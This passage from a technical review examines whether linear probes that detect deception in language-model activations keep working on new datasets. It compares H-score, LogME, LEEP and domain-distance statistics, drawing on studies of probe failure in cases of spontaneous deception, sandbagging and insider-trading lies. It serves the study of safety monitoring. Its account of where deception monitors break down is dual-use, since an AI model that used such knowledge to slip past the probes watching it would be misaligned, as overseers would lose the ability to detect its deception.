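Here s² is the average variance of the activation entries, and *a* is between 0 and 1. The standard Ledoit–Wolf formula gives the value of *a* from the activations alone. One computes the score by centring the activations, estimating Σ and *a*, computing the class averages, and inserting them into the formula. Replacing least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives the same score.

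Ibrahim and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only the final linear layer on small image tasks. Across eight settings, the correlation between the original H-score and the resulting accuracy was between −0.29 and 0.17. Shrinkage raised it to between 0.67 and 0.89.

With language-model activations, shrinkage reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. A forecaster can measure what remains by comparing the real Hₐ with values recomputed over many shuffles of the labels. Shrinkage can also hide real signal. Suppose that 100 of 8,192 directions hold 99% of the variance. With a = 0.01, the ridge penalty is about as large as the variance in each remaining direction, so any signal there counts for only half. Variance this concentrated is plausible, given that Ying and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective directions. Ibrahim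 and colleagues first reduce the activations to 128 dimensions with a random projection. Using a fixed number of dimensions makes different models easier to compare but can also lose signal.

### LogME

*LogME* also assumes a linear reader, but averages over all possible weights instead of choosing the best ones. Let F be the table of target activations, with n rows and D columns, and y the list of labels. The model behind the score has two parts:

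- Each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/α.
- Each label equals the reader's score plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β.

The evidence is the probability density of the observed labels under this model, after integrating over the weights. A plain likelihood at the best weights would reward overfitting. The evidence doesn't to the same degree, because a model flexible enough to fit any labelling has to spread its probability over all of them. Its logarithm has a closed form:

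L = (n/2) ln β + (D/2) ln α − (n/2) ln 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)mᵀm − ½ ln|A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy, the average of the weights after seeing the labels. LogME is the largest value of L over α and β, divided by n. The algorithm finds it by iteration:

1. Set α = β = 1.
2. Compute A and m. Also compute γ, the sum of βσᵢ/(α + βσᵢ) over the eigenvalues σᵢ of FᵀF. It is roughly the number of weights that the data pin down.
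3. Replace α with γ/mᵀm and β with (n − γ)/‖Fm − y‖².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until α and β settle, which in the experiments took no more than three rounds.

For a task with several classes, the procedure runs once per class, with labels of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and averages the results. For two classes, it is simpler to code the labels as 1 and −1 and run it once. The model has no constant term, so the activations should be centred first.

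In a toy example, four texts have a single activation entry each, with values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and labels −1, −1, 1 and 1. One round gives α = 1.88 and β = 3.56. They converge to 1.70 and 3.75, which gives a LogME of −1.07. If the labels are instead 1, −1, −1 and 1, which have no linear relation to the entry, LogME falls to −1.42, the lowest possible value for labels coded as ±1.

High LogME scores have no comparable scale, and the numbers shift with the label coding and class proportions. In one of *LogME*'s aircraft-recognition experiments, four models with accuracies from 81.7% to 88.1% had scores from 0.934 to 0.950. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that a LogME of 1 doesn't indicate whether transfer will be good or bad, and is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores on the same task. A forecaster who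 needs a probability or an expected AUROC would have to learn the conversion from LogME using other labelled domains.

LogME's main selling point was speed. In the vision example, fine-tuning one model with a search over settings took 161,000 seconds, while LogME took 50. In the language example, fine-tuning took 100,200 seconds and LogME took 1,157. But most of LogME's time went to extracting the features, which took 37 of the 50 seconds and 1,130 of the 1,157. A refitted probe uses the same stored activations and trains only one linear layer, so it also avoids nearly all the computation of fine-tuning. For a single layer, cross-validating a refitted probe is usually fast enough to make LogME unnecessary.

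### LEEP and its relatives

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) was designed for cases where the source classifier and the target task have different label sets, such as applying a network that recognises ImageNet objects to a task about flowers. *LEEP* therefore treats the classifier's output probabilities as "dummy" labels and estimates how they relate to the real ones.

For a probe, let q(x) be the probability it gives that text x is positive. The two dummy labels are z = 1 with probability q(x) and z = 0 with probability 1 − q(x). The computation has three steps. First, run the frozen probe on every labelled target text. Second, estimate P(y|z), the share of each dummy label's total probability that goes to texts with true label y. Third, predict each text's label by combining the two,

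P(y|x) = P(y|1)·q(x) + P(y|0)·(1 − q(x))

and average the logarithm of the probability that this gives to the true label.

Suppose that half the target texts are positive, and that the probe gives 0.9 to every positive and 0.1 to every negative. Then P(positive|1) = 0.9 and P(positive|0) = 0.1. Each text's true label gets a predicted probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so LEEP is ln 0.82, or about −0.20. An inverted probe, which gives 0.1 to every positive and 0.9 to every negative, also swaps the conditional probabilities, so its LEEP is the same even though its AUROC is 0 and the first probe's is 1.

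This happens because the second step uses the target labels to assign meaning to the probe's outputs. That is sensible when the source classes are ImageNet objects, but the operator of a frozen probe has already decided that a high score means "deceptive". The intermediate values do show the sign. If P(positive|1) is lower than P(positive|0), the probe gives positives a lower average probability than negatives. Anyone computing LEEP for a probe should therefore check those two numbers before the final score.

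Unlike AUROC, LEEP depends on how far apart the probabilities are. If the probe gives 0.6 to positives and 0.5 to negatives, it ranks them perfectly, but its LEEP is −0.683, barely above the −0.693 of a useless probe. A shift that moves a probe's outputs closer together can therefore produce a very poor LEEP without worsening the ranking.

| Output for positives | Output for negatives | Frozen AUROC | LEEP | H-score and LogME |
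|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | Same in every row |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.20 | Same in every row |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.683 | Same in every row |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | Same in every row |

*LEEP* proves that the score can't exceed the average log-likelihood of the best retrained classifier on the same features, provided the classifiers considered include the three-step predictor. So a high LEEP score guarantees a high average log-likelihood for the best refitted probe, but not for the original one.

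LEEP also depends on class proportions. A useless probe's LEEP equals minus the entropy of the labels, which is −0.693 for balanced classes and −0.056 when 1% of texts are positive. The useless probe on the rare-positive domain therefore scores higher than the 0.9/0.1 probe on balanced data. Ibrahim and colleagues propose 1 + LEEP/entropy instead, which gives 0 for the useless probe and 0.71 for the good one. This correction was unreliable in their tests on image tasks with different numbers of classes. It changed the correlation with relative accuracy from −0.95 to 0.66 for one network, but only from −0.95 to −0.73 for another.

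Four other estimators vary the same ideas, and all need target labels. *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (Tran, Nguyen and Hassner, 2019) introduced NCE, the negative conditional entropy of the target labels given source labels, which is close to LEEP with hard labels in place of probabilities. N-LEEP replaces the source classifier's outputs with membership in clusters fitted to the target features. TransRate, from *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), approximates the mutual information between features and labels by comparing how compactly the features can be encoded with and without splitting them by class. GBC, from *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2021), fits a Gaussian to each class and measures how much the Gaussians overlap.

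*ETran* (Gholami, Akbari and colleagues, 2023) adds an "energy" score that needs no labels. It is an average over the target features and is meant to show whether the target data resemble the model's training data. For classification, *ETran* adds this score to a second one that uses target labels. The two-labellings argument applies in full only to the energy score.

### What changes when the probe changes

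The H-score and LogME use only the target activations and labels, so replacing the frozen probe with its negative or with random weights changes neither score. In terms of the earlier identity, they estimate decodability but not the direction match. They can therefore predict frozen performance only where the match varies little between domains or happens to rise and fall with decodability.

For deception probes, the match varies widely. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's open-weight Gemma-2-9B and tested them on ten deception datasets. In training, the model read each of about 200 short factual statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell the two readings apart. With the instructions Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, the frozen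 probe's mean AUROC was 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a set of conversational games to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. Refitted probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

Under the Gaussian conversion, an AUROC of 0.993 implies a decodability of at least about 0.75, whose square root is 0.87. So on those nine datasets, differences in decodability could change the frozen probe's correlation with the labels by a factor of at most about 1.15. The frozen correlations ranged from about −0.22 on the worst dataset to about 0.83 on the best. Whichever dataset was the exception, the frozen AUROCs on the other nine ranged from 0.52 or lower to 0.84 or higher. An accurate H-score would have been high for all nine, so it would have been almost useless for predicting which transfers would fail.

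Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and methods of combining tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. On Gemma, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the method of combining tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. Changing the instructions or the facts changes the probe's direction but not the target activations, so all probes that use the same layer and method of combining tokens would get the same H-score and LogME. Only the layer and the method of combining tokens can change these scores, and together they explained 3.3% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma. The comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and the layer would presumably have explained more of the variation over a wider range.

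On the MASK set where the baseline scored 0.374, a probe trained with an instruction about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The target's H-score would have been the same for both probes. Natarajan and colleagues found that instruction by trying all their candidates on the labelled set, so the 0.697 is partly a result of picking the highest of many scores. They checked for this selection effect by randomly splitting each dataset in half. The best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. Using a labelled target sample to choose between frozen probes is therefore more promising than using it to compute an H-score, though the choice was least stable on the sets where all the probes did badly.

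No published study appears to have tested whether LogME, the H-score or LEEP predicts how well a safety probe transfers. The closest recent work on language models, *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, instead predicts how a fine-tuned model will perform in other domains, by finding the interpretable features that fine-tuning has shifted and correlating them with those domains. The case against using the three scores for frozen probes therefore rests on their formulas and on results like those of Natarajan and colleagues, which are enough to show that the scores can't detect an inverted probe. The scores might still correlate with frozen AUROC across a collection of domains where the direction match is always high, but whether they do in any given collection has to be tested.

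### Using the probe's own predictions as labels

All three scores need target labels. Computing them from labels that the frozen probe assigns to the target texts would be circular, because the scores would then measure how well a linear model can recover the output of a linear probe.

If the activations are Gaussian, we can calculate the H-score in advance. The frozen probe's score is then also Gaussian, so we rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 and label a text positive when its score is above 0. The probe's own score is the best linear predictor of these labels. The correlation between a standard Gaussian variable and its sign is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and squaring it gives an H-score of 2/π ≈ 0.64. Because this calculation doesn't use the true labels, the result is the same for a perfect probe, an inverted one and one with random weights.

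Moving the threshold changes the H-score, but the change isn't informative. If the probe flags a share f of the texts, and φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at the threshold, the H-score is φ²/(f(1 − f)). It is about 0.22 when the probe flags 5% of texts and 0.07 when it flags 1%. A forecaster comparing two domains this way would prefer the one where the probe flags more texts.

LEEP has the same problem. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for half the texts and 0.1 for the other half. If we label the texts with the probe's own predictions, LEEP is again ln 0.82, even if the true labels are random. With these labels, LogME also measures only how well the activations fit labels computed from those activations.

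Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so the H-score computed from the probe's own labels will vary somewhat between domains. It rises when the probe's scores form two separate clusters, because a linear function of the activations can then reproduce the labels more closely. This makes it an indirect measure of the probe's confidence, and the clusters could as easily be short and long replies as honest and deceptive ones.

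Labels from a second language model avoid this circularity, though they bring the usual errors of machine labels.

### The record in other fields

The usual measure of how well an estimator ranks pretrained models is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means chance. The weighted version counts the best models more heavily.

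*LogME* reports a weighted τ of 0.7 or 0.8 on most of nine image datasets, and a low of about 0.5, when ranking ten ImageNet models. With eight language models, the score ranked the models in exactly the right order on three of seven text-classification tasks.

More recently, *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) compared up to 15 models on recognising the stage of an operation from video frames, a task that needs expert annotators. The two datasets cover operations on the oesophagus (RAMIE) and hysterectomies (AutoLaparo). LogME ranked the models well on both. The H-score did poorly, and TransRate tended to rank better models lower, with a τ of about −0.19.

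| Study | What it ranked | Measure | LogME | H-score | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LogME* | 10 image models, on each of 9 datasets | Weighted τ | About 0.5 or higher | – | Lower than LogME |
| Pándy and colleagues | 9 image models, average over 8 datasets | Weighted τ | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 9 image models, small CIFAR-100 sample | Linear correlation | 0.71 | −0.19 (0.86 with shrinkage and projection) | 0.84 |
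| Singh and colleagues | Surgical-video models, RAMIE | Weighted τ | 0.84 | 0.37 | – |
| Singh and colleagues | Surgical-video models, AutoLaparo | Weighted τ | 0.83 | −0.20 | – |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Four of the datasets appear in both studies, and on two of them, pets and scenes, Pándy and colleagues found a negative τ for LogME. The studies used different pools of models and fine-tuned them differently. *LogME* searched over 49 combinations of settings for each model, while Pándy and colleagues used one learning rate and one training length for all, so the "true" ranking that the estimators had to match may have differed between the studies. Each group was also testing its own new estimator and found that it performed best. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations? (2022)* finds that LogME is the best on average for choosing source datasets, but that the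 best estimator changes with the set-up.

Singh and colleagues tested how much LogME's success depended on a few very good or very bad models. On the oesophagus data, removing the three best models cut τ from 0.84 to 0.24, and removing the three worst as well brought it to −0.07. On the hysterectomy data, removing the single best model cut τ from 0.83 to 0.36. They conclude that LogME separates strong models from weak ones, but is no longer useful when the candidates' accuracies are within about 5 to 7 percentage points of each other.

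This matters for probes because probes often work well at all of a language model's middle layers. If refitted probes at ten neighbouring layers have AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, the surgical results give little reason to trust LogME's ranking of those layers. LogME would be more useful for separating them from early layers where the property isn't yet readable.

One experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues resembles probe transfer more closely, because it involved two classes, one feature extractor and a shift in population. They trained a small network on users of the streaming service Twitch in one country to predict whether a user streams adult content, then froze its features. For other countries and combinations of countries, they fitted a new logistic regression and measured its accuracy. With 1,000 labelled users per target, the shrunken H-score's correlation with accuracy was between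 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the source country, and LogME's was between 0.22 and 0.65. LEEP's correlation was statistically significant for only three of the six source countries, and its highest value was 0.54. In a second version with 500 labelled users and a smaller network, the shrunken H-score's correlation fell to between 0.24 and 0.61.

Even here, the outcome was the accuracy of a refitted classifier. The 30 targets for each source were also overlapping combinations of the same five countries, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 30 independent domains. Still, the results suggest that the shrunken H-score is a reasonable first choice for predicting which domains a refitted probe would work in.

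### Where the scores still help

The clearest use is ruling out layers. A frozen probe's correlation with the labels can't exceed the square root of the decodability, so a low H-score limits every probe at that layer. If decodability is 0.1, the correlation is at most 0.32, and with balanced classes and Gaussian scores the AUROC is at most about 0.68. Changing the training data can't raise these limits, so the builder can drop the layer without testing any frozen probes on it.

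If there are enough labels to compute it, the unshrunken score is safer for this purpose, because its sampling error tends to make layers look better than they are. With fewer texts than activation entries, it is useless and the shrunken score has to replace it. A low shrunken score could mean either that the layer lacks the signal or that the penalty has suppressed it. Comparing the score with those from shuffled labels helps show whether the sample contains any detectable signal, but failing to detect one in 50 texts is weak evidence that there is none.

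The scores are less suitable for picking the best of the remaining layers. The layer with the highest H-score on the target may be a bad place for a frozen probe, as may the layers that Kamiński and colleagues chose by within-dataset performance.

LogME has some advantage when labels are very scarce and there are many candidates, such as the 1,600 produced by 80 layers in each of five models and four ways of combining tokens. It scores each candidate on every labelled text, with no held-out set, whereas cross-validation on 60 texts gives noisy estimates. In timing tests with 500 examples, 5,000 features and 50 classes, Ibrahim and colleagues computed LogME in about 0.39 seconds and the shrunken H-score in 0.37. At that speed, scoring all 1,600 candidates would take around ten minutes once the activations are stored. The builder can then refit probes for the few candidates that remain and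 measure the frozen probe's AUROC on the same labels.

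## Measuring the shape and shift of unlabelled activations

A forecaster with target texts but no labels can run the texts through the model and measure the activations. Shape statistics describe how one set of activations spreads out, and shift statistics compare the source set with the target set. Neither uses target labels, so by the two-labellings argument neither can determine a frozen probe's AUROC on the target set. They could still help predict transfer if probes tended to fail in domains whose activations look unusual.

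### How many directions the activations use

Most shape statistics start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ. These are the variances along the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Suppose that there are three, with eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

which here is 10²/66, or about 1.5. It would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1 if a single direction held all the variance. Effective rank turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) and takes the exponential of their entropy:

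effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The entropy is 0.64, so the effective rank is about 1.9. The effective rank is higher than the participation ratio because it gives more weight to directions with little variance.

Definitions of effective rank vary, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values, which for centred activations are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. That definition gives 2.6 for the same example.

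Eigenvalue decay is how quickly the sorted eigenvalues fall, usually measured by fitting λₖ ∝ k^(−a). With 8,192 activation entries, a = 1 gives a participation ratio of about 56. With a = 2 it is about 2.5, and adding more entries barely changes it.

Intrinsic dimension also accounts for curved structure. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone locates each point. Estimators infer intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours in one dimension and four times as many in two. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 for models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 entries.

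All these estimates depend on sample size. If activations varied equally in all 8,192 directions, a sample of 200 texts would still give a participation ratio of only about 195. *LiDAR* (2023) suggests that 10,000 samples may be enough to estimate effective rank well in image models. With fewer samples, the forecaster should at least use equal numbers of source and target texts.

### What shape has predicted

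Published correlations give a forecaster no general rule about whether high or low dimension is better. *RankMe* (2022) uses effective rank to compare image models trained without labels. Among models trained by the same method, those with higher rank generally supported better linear probes, on the models' training data and on new datasets. But *RankMe* describes high rank as only a necessary condition and advises against comparing models trained by different methods. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) links lower intrinsic dimension to better generalisation. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* also finds lower dimensions in better-performing Llama models, though it calls the measure a weak proxy. These results are compatible because activations can spread over many directions and still lie on a surface of low dimension.

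*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures "compression", the log-ratio of the effective dimension of a network's output to that of its input. Compression correlated with accuracy at −0.65 in image models, but with representation quality at +0.69 in 15 language models classifying news articles. Unless the two experiments use different sign conventions, anyone who used the image result to rank the language models would have ranked them backwards.

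The most careful positive result comes from Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with many different settings, keeping test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network's features and fitted new linear classifiers to images of other classes. The participation ratio of each original class, which measures how many dimensions its features effectively occupy, strongly predicted how well the new classifiers did, even though it was measured on source images alone. The new classifiers were less accurate when the network represented each original class in fewer dimensions.

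Chou and colleagues also compared pairs of published weights for the same architecture. Two related geometric measures identified the better member of the pair in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while accuracy on the source data did so only 37% of the time. All of these results concern refitted classifiers. When the images were corrupted, for instance with noise, but the classes stayed the same, the original network could classify them without refitting. That is closer to using a frozen probe, and there the geometric pattern did not hold and source accuracy was the best predictor.

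Kulkarni and colleagues found that the geometry of a language model's weights and activations had little value for predicting performance. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn final activations into word predictions. Loss on unfamiliar text closely followed loss on familiar text but was not consistently related to rank, which depended heavily on training choices such as batch size. The shape of the last layer's activations didn't explain the differences in performance either.

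These studies also mostly compare different models, and even a reliable rule for choosing among models wouldn't show which of two target domains the probe will fail on.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five open-weight models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank, a measure of shape, fell close to 1 in the layers that separated the copies best. In two Gemma-2 models, it stayed between about 60 and 234 at every layer. Yet for all four models, frozen probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on MMLU questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions.

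Five models are too few for a correlation, and Zolfaghari didn't compute one. The good transfer to MMLU may also overstate how well the probes detect dishonesty, because similar probes could distinguish two copies of a model fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty. Still, effective rank did not indicate which transfers would fail.

No published study appears to have tested whether RankMe or the participation ratio predicts how well a frozen safety probe transfers. Checkervarty reports a null result for activation properties as predictors, but Duan's predictor of probe failure after model updates includes features of the base model's geometry.

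### Three distances between domains

The simplest measure of shift is how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, compute it as follows:

1. Label every source text 0 and every target text 1, ignoring the property that the probe detects.
2. Split the combined set in half and train linear classifiers on one half, with a range of regularisation strengths.
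3. Take the lowest error rate ε on the other half and compute 2(1 − 2ε).

The result is the proxy A-distance. With equal numbers of texts from each domain, it is 0 for a classifier that can only guess (50% error) and 2 for a perfect one. An error of 2% gives 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.02) = 1.92.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts' activations are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source set, plus the average within the target set, minus twice the average between the sets. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses the common default, a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between texts. In high dimensions, most pairs of texts are nearly the same distance apart, so their similarities barely differ. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under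 Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) cites experiments in which MMD became worse at detecting a shift as dimension grew and sample size stayed fixed.

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances:

F = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + trace(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_SΣ_T)^½)

With a single activation entry, F is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, F is 9 + 1 = 10. Including the covariances makes sense for a linear probe, since *Theoretic Analysis and Extremely Easy Algorithms for Domain Adaptive Feature Learning* (2015) argues that linear classifiers need source and target to have similar second moments.

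Fréchet distance has no fixed conversion to accuracy, so *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) learns the relation between them for image classifiers. According to *CAME* (2023), the method synthesises many test sets, records each one's distance from the training set and the classifier's accuracy on it, and fits a regression that predicts accuracy on an unlabelled set from its distance.

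The main weakness of this approach is that real shifts may not resemble the synthetic ones. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) found accuracy much easier to predict on synthetic test sets than on real ones, probably because the regression had learned from synthetic sets. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that regressions on a simple alternative to distances, the change in a classifier's average confidence, predicted accuracy significantly better than regressions on distances.

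### The bound and the term that needs labels

The usual justification for measuring domain distance is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that for any classifier in a chosen family, such as all linear ones,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Each pair of classifiers in the family has a disagreement rate in the source domain and another in the target domain. The quantity d is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs, and it can be estimated without labels. λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

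Computing λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, because praise for a book and praise for a saucepan use many of the same words, but it is much less safe between different kinds of deception.

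A small λ doesn't guarantee that the frozen probe will work. Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe did well on all their domains, so λ was probably small. But the probe trained only on the expectation-inverted set did worse than chance on ordinary truth, which is consistent with the theorem when d is large.

A small distance between domains doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which evenly spaced points on a line alternate between the two domains. Every source point is negative and every target point is positive. The distance between the domains becomes arbitrarily small as the points get closer together, and a threshold can label either domain perfectly on its own. But the best threshold for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

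With language-model activations, the bound also gives no useful numbers. Half of 1.92 is 0.96, so for a probe with 1% source error, the bound on target error is 97% before adding λ. Even that isn't strictly valid, because the proxy A-distance tends to underestimate d. The omitted sampling term is about 12 at 95% confidence for 8,192 activation entries and 20,000 unlabelled texts from each domain, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take around 550 million texts per domain.

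### Why the distance hits its ceiling

A linear domain classifier can combine small differences across thousands of activation entries. Suppose 8,192 uncorrelated entries each have a standard deviation of 1, and the domains' means differ by 0.045 in each. The means are then 0.045 × √8192, or about 4.1, standard deviations apart along the best direction. With Gaussian activations and enough texts to find that direction, the classifier's error is 2% and the distance is 1.92. With 100 such entries, the error would be 41% and the distance 0.36.

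Almost any two datasets differ by that much, since topic, length and formatting all affect the activations. These differences need not hurt the probe. Suppose we add the same vector to every target activation. As the vector gets longer, the Fréchet distance grows without limit, and a domain classifier can eventually separate the domains perfectly. But the frozen probe's scores on the target data all shift by the same amount, so only the threshold may need to change.

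Ganin and colleagues' data show the same mismatch. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of another, covering all twelve transfers among four kinds. The inputs were either word counts or features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The autoencoder features made the domains easier to tell apart, yet a linear classifier's average accuracy rose from 76% to 80%. These features were also six times as long as the word counts, and Ganin and colleagues note that the distance between domains tends to rise with length. Their own training method, by contrast, improves transfer by making the domains harder to distinguish. In *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019), new features raised the distance on some datasets and lowered it on others, with satisfactory transfer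 in both cases.

### Transfer that works in one direction

All three distances are the same when source and target are swapped, but transfer often isn't. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B in two settings. In the instructed setting, the prompt tells the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gives the model a reason to deceive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on the spontaneous set.

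That gap is modest, but it is much larger for classifiers that also distinguish the two types of deception:

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified | Honest replies identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |

The classifier trained on instructed deception labelled most spontaneous deception as honest. These results are accuracies, not AUROCs, so a general drop in the classifier's deception scores could explain part of the failure, and new thresholds might fix that part. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better. Alternatively, the noisier labels for spontaneous deception, which came from a language model, may have kept the probe from relying on quirks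 of the dataset. Either way, a symmetric distance would predict the same transfer in both directions, and at least one of those predictions would be badly wrong here.

The ordinary cosine between two probe directions is symmetric too, and it is also unreliable in other settings. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the angle between two models' safety directions did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked.

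The direction match uses the target domain's covariance, so it can change when the source and target domains are swapped. Suppose the earlier probe directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) come from domains A and B. If the two activation entries have variances of 1 and 0.01 in A, the match there is 0.83, so B's probe should work on A. If both variances are 1 in B, the match there is −0.8, so A's probe would be inverted on B.

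### Which components transfer

A one-sided measure, such as how much of the target's variation lies in directions where the source also varies, needs no target labels but can miss a transfer failure. Yoo and Skapars' experiments show why. They trained on 231 roleplaying replies, 172 of them deceptive, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues had found that this layer transferred best across domains, so the choice of layer already relied on labels from several datasets. Yoo and Skapars then kept the top 100 principal components of the source activations.

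Refitted probes did much better using only those 100 components than the frozen probe did using the full activations. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the insider-trading set about reporting a trade, 0.874 on the one about confirming that the trade used no inside information, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Checking whether the source components covered the target would not have indicated a problem.

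Yoo and Skapars used target labels to select components, to test whether source-trained weights could do better with fewer of them. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved target AUROC, fitting the probe's weights to source data each time. They stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001, and evaluated on target examples held out from the selection. On average this kept 15, 8 and 14 components for the three sets. AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the refitted probes' 0.936 and 0.869. So the source data contained directions that transferred, but training on all the activations had not isolated them.

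They then tried to find those components by simpler rules:

- **Variance.** Taking the same number of top components by variance matched the guided selection on the easy set, insider-trading confirmation, and fell far behind on the other two.
- **Source weights.** Components that a source-trained probe weighted heavily transferred about as badly as the full activations.
- **Target separability.** This rule ranked components by the weights of a probe trained on target labels. It did well on insider-trading reports, worse than the guided selection on confirmations, and below chance on sandbagging.

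The last result looks odd because the rule uses target labels. A likely reason is that the rule ranks components by the size of their weights and ignores the sign. A component can separate the classes well in both domains but in opposite directions, in which case source-trained weights push the score the wrong way.

The failure of variance is also evidence against the shape statistics. For insider-trading reports, the guided selection on the full target set included components 62, 66, 89 and 93, which rank low in variance. Such components hardly affect the participation ratio, so two domains could have the same ratio even if these components carry the signal in only one of them.

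Yoo and Skapars had more success using a language model as a judge. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring source examples, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both runs. One of the top-rated components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status received a 3.

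A probe trained on those 19 components scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. These scores close 78% and 25% of the respective gaps between the frozen baseline and the guided selection. The confirmation set was uninformative because the baseline was already close to the ceiling. The judge had no target data, but it made mistakes: the guided selection used the medical-leave component on both of the hard sets.

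This method is more useful for building a better probe than for predicting whether a probe will transfer. The judge's ratings were the same for every target, so a forecaster couldn't have used them to predict that the probe would improve much more on insider-trading reports than on sandbagging. The results also come from one model and one source dataset. But a forecaster could use the judge's descriptions to spot a probe that relies on source-specific wording, which isn't possible with any of the statistics above.

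### Which statistics are worth computing

The participation ratio takes seconds to compute and is a good check for faults in the pipeline. If it is 40 on source texts and 1.1 on target texts, a single direction accounts for nearly all the target variation. The cause might be one activation entry with huge values, or padding tokens included in the average by mistake. A large change is a reason to inspect the activations before forecasting transfer, but a normal value is no evidence that the probe will transfer.

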